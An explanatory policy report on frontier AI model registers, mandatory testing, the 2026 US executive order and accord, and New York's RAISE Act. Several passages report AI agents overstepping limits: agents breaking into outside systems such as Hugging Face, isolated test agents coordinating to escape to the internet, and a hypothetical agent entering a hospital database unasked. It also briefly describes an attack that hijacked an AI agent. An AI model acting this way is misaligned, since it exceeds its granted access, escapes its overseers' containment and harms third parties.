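# Model registration and mandatory safety testing for advanced AI

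## What it means to register and test an AI model by law

Governments in the United States, Europe and Asia have begun to write laws for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Some of these laws require a company to enter its models in an official record. Others require it to test a model for dangerous abilities, publish a plan for handling them, or wait for permission before release. These duties place very different burdens on a company and give a government very different powers, though public debate often calls them all "regulation" or "licensing". Registering a model tells the state that it exists, while an approval requirement lets an official block its release unless the company convinces them that it is safe enough.

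### Frontier models and their weights

The laws cover frontier models, which the Center for American Progress defines in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". That standard changes every few months, so legislators usually add a more stable test, most often the amount of computation used in training. The think tank counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

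The core of a frontier model is a very large set of numbers called weights, which determine how strongly its internal units affect one another. The weights are learned from data rather than written by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the process. The developer first collects and cleans a huge amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, software runs the model through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on narrower material and rewards the outputs it wants. Finally, the developer builds a product around the model, with a chat window, filters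 that block harmful requests and, increasingly, tools that let the model act on a computer as an "agent".

A company can use a model internally long before releasing it to the public, a practice known as internal deployment, and outsiders learn little about models at that stage. The company also continues to fine-tune the model after release, so customers in December may be using a different version from the one testers examined in September.

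Much also depends on who holds the weights. With a closed model, customers send requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can watch for misuse, tighten the filters or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them. This helps researchers and poorer organisations and, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, spreads power more widely, but nobody can recall the weights once they are published. Developers of closed models rely on training, content filters and enforcement of their usage policies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that none of these gives reliable assurance once the weights are public. The *Singapore Consensus* puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the closed ones.

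### The harms the rules aim at

Frontier laws target rare and very large harms, and leave most of AI's problems, such as lost jobs or false information, to other parts of the law. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill published by Rep. Trahan's office, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. California and New York use the same figures.

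Biological and chemical weapons are one such harm. Models can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. It is hard to judge how much the need for materials and equipment still holds such a novice back.

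The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose models.

Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The same report, which covers evidence up to December 2025, judged that systems of that time lacked the abilities for this, though they were improving in relevant areas. Events in the following year made that judgment less reassuring. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, cites models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Those incidents fall well short of a permanent loss of control, but they mean that part of the concern now rests on recorded events rather than theory.

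### Six duties, from lightest to heaviest

| Duty | What the developer must do | What the state may do in return |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Only what it has agreed to, such as giving officials early access | Test the model, give advice and make requests |
| Registration | Enter itself or its model, with set facts, in an official record | Penalise a missing or false entry |
| Published safety plan | Write, publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents | Check the company's claims and penalise it for false statements or broken promises |
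| Mandatory evaluation | Test the model for listed dangers, or let others do so, and hand over the results | Demand tests and corrections, and penalise a refusal |
| Approval | Apply with evidence and wait for an answer | Allow the release, refuse it or attach conditions |
| Prohibition | Refrain from building or releasing the models that the ban covers | Stop the work and punish those who continue |

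Real laws combine the duties in these rows. For example, a law that requires a safety plan may also require test results. Requiring approval is the largest step, because the state then decides when a model can be released. Under the lighter duties, the developer makes that decision, even if it has to file documents or fix problems.

People most easily confuse registration with approval, and the older drug industry shows the difference. In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a new medicine, with rare exceptions. It must demonstrate that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use and that it can manufacture the drug to federal standards. The company also registers its factory and lists its products with the FDA, but this does not show that the drug is safe or effective. An FDA presentation on the registration and listing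 rule emphasizes that neither step means approval, and warns that some companies cite their entry in the agency's database as if it did.

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, applies both tools to one industry, requiring registration for thousands of substances and permission for a few. Anyone who makes or imports one tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency, on the principle "No Data, no Market", as the German safety institute BAuA explains in *The REACH Regulation*. A firm that makes five tonnes of a dye each year, for example, files its data and can then sell the dye. If regulators later find that the dye is a substance of very high concern, they add it to a candidate list, and suppliers must provide safety information even before any authorisation is required. According to the German accident insurance body DGUV, the European Commission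 uses that list to choose which substances will need authorisation, which Bulgaria's Ministry of Environment and Water describes as a separate procedure from registration.

This second pattern is closer to what advocates of AI registers have in mind. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national database of frontier models that excludes licensing requirements and mandatory standards. Under the proposal, governments would use the register to learn which models exist, so that later rules can cover them. The comparison with medicines is weaker in one respect, because the FDA judges a drug for a stated use, while a general-purpose model has no single use to be judged for.

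### One model under each rule

Suppose a US company starts training a model named Alder in January. Its engineers begin to use Alder in April, and the company plans a public release for September. In November, Alder, working as an agent for a customer, breaks into a hospital database that the customer never told it to access.

A ban on development applies in January, because it forbids the training run itself. Most of the other duties have little effect that early. McKernon and colleagues would require an entry in the register only before public deployment. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the basis of voluntary federal testing in the United States, the company may, but need not, ask officials whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". A safety-plan law already applies, since the company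 should be training Alder in line with its published plan. Even the approval system in the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill of December 2026, would leave the company free to train. The draft SAFE AI Act in the House would apply earlier. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, to make companies accept limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

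By April, Alder is in use inside the company, perhaps writing code with access to internal systems, but most of these rules do not yet apply to it. The window for voluntary testing opens no more than 30 days before the company gives Alder to other trusted partners. The register has no entry for Alder, and MONITOR's approval is months away. Yet a model that can escape its developer's control can do so from inside the company as well as from a customer's computer. A mandatory-evaluation law protects against this danger only if it covers internal use. The SAFE AI draft would do so by placing government evaluators in AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release.

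September is when the duties differ most visibly. Say the company's own tests suggest that Alder could help a novice make a nerve agent.

- Under voluntary testing, officials may learn of the result and urge delay, and the company may decline.
- Under registration, the company files the facts that McKernon and colleagues list, among them training compute, the type and source of its data, security measures and the results of its evaluations. A complete entry permits release. A missing one would bring a fine set as a share of annual turnover, and businesses that use frontier models would have to check that Alder is on the register.
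- Under a published plan, the company must do whatever it promised to do after such a result. A vague promise binds it loosely.
- Under mandatory evaluation, it must hand the result to the regulator and may have to correct the fault.
- Under approval, it waits, and the regulator can refuse.

In a variant between the last two, the regulator can block a release but developers don't have to ask it first. Hashim and colleagues describe all three of the main bills in Congress (the revised FRONTIER Act is the third) as giving the government power to block dangerous models, with only MONITOR making approval a general condition of release. The difference matters when the regulator is slow or short of staff, because Alder would then be released by default under a power to block but held back under an approval requirement.

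After the November break-in, officials can use a register to find out which company is responsible for Alder. A safety-plan law like those in California, New York and Illinois would require the company to report the break-in if it met the legal definition of a reportable incident. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would go further. According to Rep. Lieu's office, its requirements include being able to shut systems down and preserving forensic records. These rules work fully only if the company still controls Alder. If it published the weights in September, it can report the break-in and withdraw its own service, but copies will keep running on other people's machines. Rules for developers can therefore contain an open-weight model only until it is released.

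### From 2023 to December 2026

China's interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and that October President Biden signed an executive order that placed reporting duties on AI and cloud companies. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, California passed its safety-plan law, SB 53, that September, and South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. By October 2026, when the American Enterprise Institute published *Regulating the Frontier*, New York and Illinois had enacted laws like California's. Federal policy changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, and the company took them offline. At the end of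 June, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI was restricting its new model at the administration's request. The White House completed its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions*. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That month six companies signed a White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls, which Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The first week of December brought the MONITOR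 and SAFE AI proposals and a 31 December deadline for the six companies to hire outside auditors, though hiring them remains voluntary, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

Trump opposes new restrictions from Congress, and House Speaker Mike Johnson says that companies can regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China, as Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell wants strong federal standards with independent testing, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to run a testing programme. Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced MONITOR, favours requiring approval. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for prohibiting the development of AI that far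 exceeds human abilities until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's export controls and release-by-release requests already amount to licensing without a statute, and wants Congress to replace them with a limited power under court review. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, as CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). OpenAI complied with the June request but said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

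## Voluntary testing and a single national rule

A person can think frontier models are dangerous and still oppose a law requiring companies to test them. The opening section of Executive Order 14409 acknowledges "new national security considerations" from advanced AI and also rejects "overly burdensome regulation." Supporters of voluntary testing expect agreements between companies and security agencies to reduce the danger faster than a statute could. Many also want one national policy instead of separate state laws.

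### The case against compulsion

Technical rules go out of date quickly. In December 2024 a House task force published a long report of principles and proposals for AI legislation. By September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson had told reporters that advances in AI and the difficulty of reaching consensus had made it "obsolete", Duball reports. If Congress had enacted the proposals, it would have needed another act to correct them, and developers might meanwhile have spent money on tests that missed the newest dangers. This is a good argument against writing a particular test into a statute, but a weaker one against a general duty to test, because Congress can let an agency set and revise the details.

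A review also gives foreign developers time to catch up. The administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) makes freedom from "bureaucratic red tape" a condition of American leadership in AI. How much a delay matters depends on the size of the lead. If an American developer were six months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival, a 90-day wait before each release would halve its lead in the market. Its research lead would shrink much less, since it could keep using the model and training its successor while officials ran their tests.

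Opponents of compulsion also argue that companies share more when they have less to fear. Government testers want things that a company can easily hold back, such as its engineers' time or a version of the model without its safeguards. If a bad result could lead to a fine or a blocked release, the company has a reason to keep the tests narrow and have its lawyers answer the questions. Yet aircraft makers work closely with regulators who can ground their planes, so companies can cooperate under compulsory rules. The opponents' argument is strongest while officials are still learning how to test and need the companies to teach them.

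The fourth complaint is that each state could define a frontier model differently and set its own reporting deadline, even though developers sell the same model nationwide. The strictest state would then in effect set national policy. So far, California, New York and Illinois have passed similar safety-plan laws, so this burden is still mostly hypothetical for frontier developers. It is more immediate for companies that also sell chatbots or hiring software, because state legislators have concentrated on chatbots and automated decisions.

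### What Mythos changed

The Trump administration began by removing oversight. The action plan lists the repeal of President Biden's AI order as an achievement, saying the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Anthropic's Mythos model made this position harder to maintain. The company gave Mythos only to a small group of trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, and had just added another 150 organisations when Trump signed the June order, according to Fortune (2026).

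A model that finds unknown flaws in software threatens everyone's networks, including the government's. Defenders who get the model first can also run it on their own systems and repair the flaws before an attacker finds them. The administration therefore had a reason to want early access even if it did not want to regulate anyone. Much of the order concerns defence. It directs agencies to strengthen their networks, sets up a clearinghouse for government and industry to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing repairs, and calls for helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI tools to protect themselves.

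A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported argument inside the administration before the order, between people worried about cyberattacks and people who wanted to avoid regulation. In early May, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee testing before release. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, saw the plan as a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*).

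The order that followed was milder than this suggested. Trump called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, and told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it." Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the cancellation to concern about American competitiveness. Earlier drafts would have given the government access 90 days ahead, and the final text allows up to 30. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the order as narrower than the version Trump had planned to sign. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) describes it as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. Both may be right, since changing 90 days to 30 altered little of the text but cut the testing time by two-thirds.

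### How the June order works

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a system with the following steps.

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests for advanced cyber abilities. The NSA director consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
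2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets that standard.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the company's secrets and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government may together choose the partners who get the model early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.
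5. The developer releases the model when it likes. The order gives officials no way to extend the 30 days or refuse a release.

The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so Alder, the imaginary model, would not be covered for the risk that it could help a novice make a nerve agent. A developer also cannot tell from public documents whether its model meets the threshold. It has to ask, and a developer that never asks can release the model without breaking any rule in the order.

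The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come long before the public gets the model. Morrison Foerster's summary instead describes them as running before "deployment". If a company plans to give a new model to a group of banks on 1 September, the government's access can begin on 2 August. The public release might follow in December, when officials could have had the model for four months if the company let them keep using it. If the company releases a model to everyone at once, the order provides for at most 30 days of access before the public release.

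The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits what officials can do under that section but leaves their powers under other laws intact, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model knows that the government has such powers. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein analyse the order in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, written for Lawfare, a site on law and national security.

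The 60 days ended on 1 August. Officials said in a statement, which Goryachev quotes on a personal blog, that the framework was "complete by the deadline" and that talks with industry about next steps were under way. White House officials reviewed the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. The White House has kept it secret, so outsiders cannot tell which companies have agreed to take part, what happens when a test goes badly, or whether the government has ever used its full 30 days.

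OpenAI, Anthropic and Google welcomed the order. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, also welcomed it but had criticisms.

### CAISI and its British counterpart

The order does not name a role for CAISI. CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes part only through consultation with the Commerce Department, and the NSA director decides which models the order covers. CAISI gets access to models through agreements with their developers. It signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. These gave it access to the companies' major new models before and after public release. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and directed it towards national security and industry standards, but kept the agreements.

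In 2025, voluntary testing led to a quick fix for two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI staff found that an attacker who combined the flaws with a trick to mislead the model could take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI reported that the attack worked about half the time and that it fixed the flaws within one business day. A regulator with the power to order a fix could hardly have got one sooner. But OpenAI had little to lose by fixing flaws that exposed its own customers. Companies may be less willing to cooperate when the remedy is to postpone a profitable launch, and CAISI's small staff limits how often it can look for such cases.

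The British AI Security Institute works on the same basis, with no legal right to see a model without the developer's consent. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its work covers biological and chemical risks and the strength of a model's safeguards, as well as the cyber abilities on which the American order concentrates. It also publishes some of its findings. In November 2024, for example, the British and American institutes issued a joint report on their pre-release tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

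Leading developers backed government testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, but Politico reported the following April that most had yet to let the institute test a model before release. British officials have little leverage over the leading developers because most are American. They can offer skilled testers and useful results, and the joint work of late 2024 suggests that this eventually persuaded at least some developers to grant access.

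The Labour government that took office in July 2024 said it would seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. It had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025, so the institute still depended on the companies' consent more than two years after its founding.

### The September accord

The June order deals mainly with what people might do with a capable model. Over the summer, what models did themselves caused alarm. In late July, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic were found to have entered other companies' systems without permission, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On 29 September, Trump met AI executives at the White House, and they signed a *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, generally known as the accord.

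Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the accord's signatories: Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Under the accord, each company sets up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. The controls should also give the responsible staff enough authority to keep models from breaking into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor check whether the controls work, and a committee of the company's board evaluates both reports.

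Publicly traded companies have their accounts checked in much the same way. Managers maintain the controls, auditors test them, and a committee of directors receives the results. But American law also regulates these auditors, and a public board inspects their work, while the accord has nothing comparable. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, calls for rules for the auditors themselves, so that firms that don't do the work properly can't undercut those that do. Sullivan's firm would profit from a larger audit market, but the worry is reasonable, because the audited company chooses and pays its auditor and, without a common standard, can choose a lenient one.

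In early October, Trump announced a body to oversee AI policy. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its head and Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the group began by asking the president's science advisers for a report on risk. The report will cover biosecurity and the control of models as well as cybersecurity, a much wider scope than that of the June benchmark.

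On 3 December members of the task force met the six companies and agreed on the dates listed in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. An auditor who starts work in December may therefore wait a month for the standards to judge the company by. Each company also sets its own standards, so two companies can be held to different ones and both pass.

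### Can a promise bind a company?

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. A company that dismisses its auditor breaks its promise to the president but does not break the law. The process ends with reports to the company's own directors, who may let the release go ahead even if the reports show that the controls are failing.

Critics see this as a serious weakness because the companies are competing. A developer that delays a model to fix a fault may lose customers to one that doesn't, and each has a reason to hurry if it expects the others to hurry. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued after the signing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in this competition would reduce the risks. On the day of the meeting, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about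 the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. If the report is right, staff had already seen a problem, so more internal review would help with such a failure only if the reviewers could make managers act.

The accord's defenders reply that the companies have strong reasons to keep their word. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," Trump told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Existing law partly supports this. OpenAI already faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A public promise can also create legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers, and shareholders can sue over false statements. But Trump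 did not mention the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

Defenders can also point out that the companies signed in an afternoon while Congress was deadlocked, and that Zuckerberg called the commitments a start. The text leaves room for Congress to turn the steps into law later. If Congress did, the companies would already have auditors and board committees, and legislators could see what had worked.

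The reply is partly right. A company that breaks its promise faces lawsuits and a damaged reputation, but usually only after the harm is done and only if someone outside the company finds out. The signatories say the auditors' reports go to the board. The accord would be much stronger if the findings were public, or at least routinely went to the government.

### One rule in place of fifty

The administration wants to limit the states' role as well. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025.

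A president cannot repeal a state law by decree, so the order applied pressure in other ways. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance by arguing that they unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it found onerous, and put some of those states' federal broadband money at risk. White House advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws except on some subjects, such as child safety. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. That law concerns unfair decisions by AI systems in areas such as hiring and lending, and has little to do with testing frontier models.

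Lawsuits remove state laws one at a time, and only if the government wins. A single national rule has to come from Congress. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from the first week of June 2026, would create a federal framework for governing AI and bar certain state AI laws for three years. The time limit makes it much milder than the moratorium the Senate rejected. Supporters can argue that developers would get a period of stable rules, and that states would regain their powers if Congress did not renew the bar.

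Whether the states should accept such a bargain depends on what federal rules they would get in return. If Congress wrote duties like California's into national law, frontier developers would have one set of forms instead of several, and the public would lose little. But Trump opposes new federal restrictions, and the existing federal system is voluntary. If a federal bar on state laws covered the safety-plan laws and left only that system in their place, no law in the United States would require a frontier developer to publish a safety plan.

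Three years is also a long time in this field, since the Biden order, its repeal and the release of Mythos all came within the three years before the draft. The argument that rules become outdated faster than models is therefore also a reason to worry about a three-year bar. The bar could also weaken the accord, because state laws that require companies to report serious incidents are one of the few ways outsiders can learn that a company's internal controls have failed.

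## Public registers and the choice of which models to list

Officials can hold a company to its promises only if they know which models it has built, and at present they mostly depend on the company to tell them. Supporters of a register want to fix this before anyone settles the debate over tests and permits. They argue that a government can't judge how strictly to regulate frontier models if it doesn't know how many there are in its own country.

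### From a commentary to a design

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed a confidential government register four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. They complained that policymakers knew only what companies chose to disclose, and that even developers could only guess what their rivals were training. They also thought it undemocratic for executives who answer to shareholders to decide alone how fast the technology should spread.

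Under the plan, anyone who developed a model slightly more capable than GPT-4 would describe its size, training methods, training data and known abilities to a secure office, perhaps in the Commerce or Energy Department. The developer would keep the weights and the data. The law would forbid anyone to deploy or use an unregistered model.

Hadfield and colleagues expected registration to separate scrupulous developers from the rest, because anyone who avoided such a light requirement would attract attention. That distinction was of little use in 2023, when only a few well-known companies could afford to train a model that would require registration. It becomes more useful as costs fall and lesser-known companies train comparable models.

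A year later Hadfield joined Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser and Deric Cheng to turn the idea into a detailed design. McKernon and colleagues give the register four aims:

- Officials could follow what the leading models can do and what risks they carry.
- Regulators could find the models that a rule covers and check whether their developers obey it.
- Legislators could write narrower rules, because they would know which models share a dangerous feature.
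- Civil servants would build up technical skill by running the register and reading what companies file.

Because of the last aim, they want a government agency to run the register itself. They point to industries where governments delegated such work and regretted it. Reliance on private credit ratings contributed to the 2008 mortgage crisis, and investigators of the Boeing crashes criticized a system that let the company certify parts of its own aircraft.

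McKernon and colleagues leave out licensing because they think it suits mature industries, where regulators understand the risks and the remedies, and AI safety testing had not reached that stage. They deny that the register is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they also list licensing, compulsory off switches and restricted access to the strongest models among the measures it would make possible. Opponents of licensing therefore have some reason to be wary. Still, legislators would have to vote for each measure separately, and they might equally learn from the filings that the measures are unnecessary.

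### What a company would file, and when

Each entry would begin with the developer's legal name, tax or business number and an emergency contact. The developer would then report the model's size, its training compute, the amount and types of its training data, and a description of its design just detailed enough for an expert to tell it from similar models. The developer would also say whether users can get the weights, training data or source code. Finally, it would describe its security measures, the model's main uses, the tests it has run and how it monitors the model for problems after release.

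Officials could check some of these entries more easily than others. McKernon and colleagues ask for compute and model size to be accurate to within 10%, and the amount of data to within 5%. Their summary of the fields includes the origin of the data, but their detailed recommendation leaves it out at first because companies guard their sources closely and could be sued over them.

The register requires developers to report the results of any tests they ran, but does not require them to run any. As a result, a company that tests its model thoroughly reports more problems to officials than one that barely tests. The proposal leaves this weakness in place for now and would require specific tests once researchers have developed better ones.

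A developer would have to register a model before giving the public access to it. Earlier registration would give officials more time, but the developer would not yet know the model's final abilities, and many experimental models are never released. Other industries register products sooner; pesticide makers, for example, must do so before manufacturing. McKernon and colleagues concede that a model can do harm before release, and they eventually want governments to examine models during development.

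That concession matters more after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, explains that most of the OpenAI agents involved were copies of an internal research model the company had never released. OpenAI was testing their cyber abilities with the usual safeguards off. The agents were supposed to stay isolated, but they found a way to communicate, reached the internet together and broke in. A register that lists models only once they are publicly released would not have included that model.

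Developers would review each registered model's entry twice a year. To limit paperwork, a developer could group similar versions into a family and file a full entry only for the strongest. A new version would need its own full entry if it exceeded the previous strongest by 20% in size, compute, data or a listed dangerous ability. If the registered version had 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), one with 210 billion would only need to be named in the file, while one with 250 billion would need a full entry. Because a company might try to put all its models into one family, every member would carry the duties of the most tightly regulated one.

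The government would publish a searchable register and give each model an identifier. Business customers would have to check the register, much as American employers must check that new employees may legally work. This requirement would be the main pressure on developers to comply, and fines set as a share of their annual turnover would be secondary.

This arrangement needs fewer inspectors than a system of fines alone, but customers often can't tell whether a model missing from the list is illegal or simply too small to need an entry. McKernon and colleagues expect large customers to solve this by demanding a written guarantee from the developer. That would probably work for a bank or a phone maker, which has lawyers and bargaining power, but less well for a small firm that buys access online.

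### The federal reporting duty

The United States briefly had something close to a federal register. President Biden's October 2023 order required developers to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Developers of models that could have both civilian and military uses had to report their current and planned training, who owned the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests.

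The order applied earlier in development than the register McKernon and colleagues proposed, because it covered planned training as well as finished models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports covering the past quarter and the next six months. McKernon and colleagues thought this was too frequent to justify the work. No existing model had crossed the main threshold by then, and President Trump revoked the order four months later, so the reporting requirement was never properly tested. The revocation also shows the risk of basing a register on a president's order instead of a statute.

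### New York's list of companies

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. DIGIT, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the system. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and companies have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

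The statement contains:

- the company's name and any other names it trades under;
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York;
- its major owners;
- three people whom officials can contact.

A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company names only those who own 50% or more, so a company without such an owner would name no one. Companies renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change or a model gets a new owner.

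The statute does not require the statement to name any of a company's models, so a company with five frontier models can file the same information as a company with one. Officials can't learn from the statement how much compute went into a model or what it can do. Other parts of the act require safety plans and reports on risk, but they don't require the facts about each model to be kept in one record. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, officials could use the list to find out whom to call, but not to work out which other companies have a similar model.

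DIGIT may be able to widen the list without new legislation, because the act lets it prescribe the form and contents of the statement and adopt rules on further reporting where that would help safety and transparency. It is less clear whether the office could use more information. Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, on 21 September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), about seven weeks before the portal opened. Large developers will pay for the office in proportionate shares. California's law has no such charge, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

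A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day on top of any other liability. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. A company that fears only the daily penalty could afford to ignore the duty, though complying also costs little. A company that files truthfully and pays its share can go ahead with its model, because the statute gives DIGIT no power to judge whether a model is safe enough. This is so even though the statute's wording, that no large developer "may" develop a model without a statement, can sound like licensing.

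### Counting the operations

Any register needs a rule for deciding which models belong on it, and most laws on frontier models use training compute. Engineers usually estimate it with a short formula:

C = 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the small pieces of text or other data on which the model trains. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes roughly four more.

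Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

C = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25

The result is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 threshold that New York and the other American states use. The same training run can therefore create duties under EU law but not under New York's. To exceed the American threshold with a model of the same size, the developer would need to train it on about 83 trillion tokens.

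For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should be the number of active parameters. If the 200-billion-parameter model used only 20 billion for each token, its training compute would fall to 1.8 × 10^24, below both thresholds.

McKernon and colleagues give an example of a rule that tries to avoid relying on a single number. It would list any model that reaches 10^26 operations, 10^14 tokens or 10^12 active parameters. It would also list a model above 10^23 operations if the model specialised in certain dangerous fields, or if someone had shown that it makes work in them easier. Those fields include biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's ability to copy itself. The table applies the different thresholds to five imaginary models.

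| Model | Operations | EU line (10^25) | US state line (10^26) | Example rule of McKernon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below | Only with a dangerous speciality or ability |
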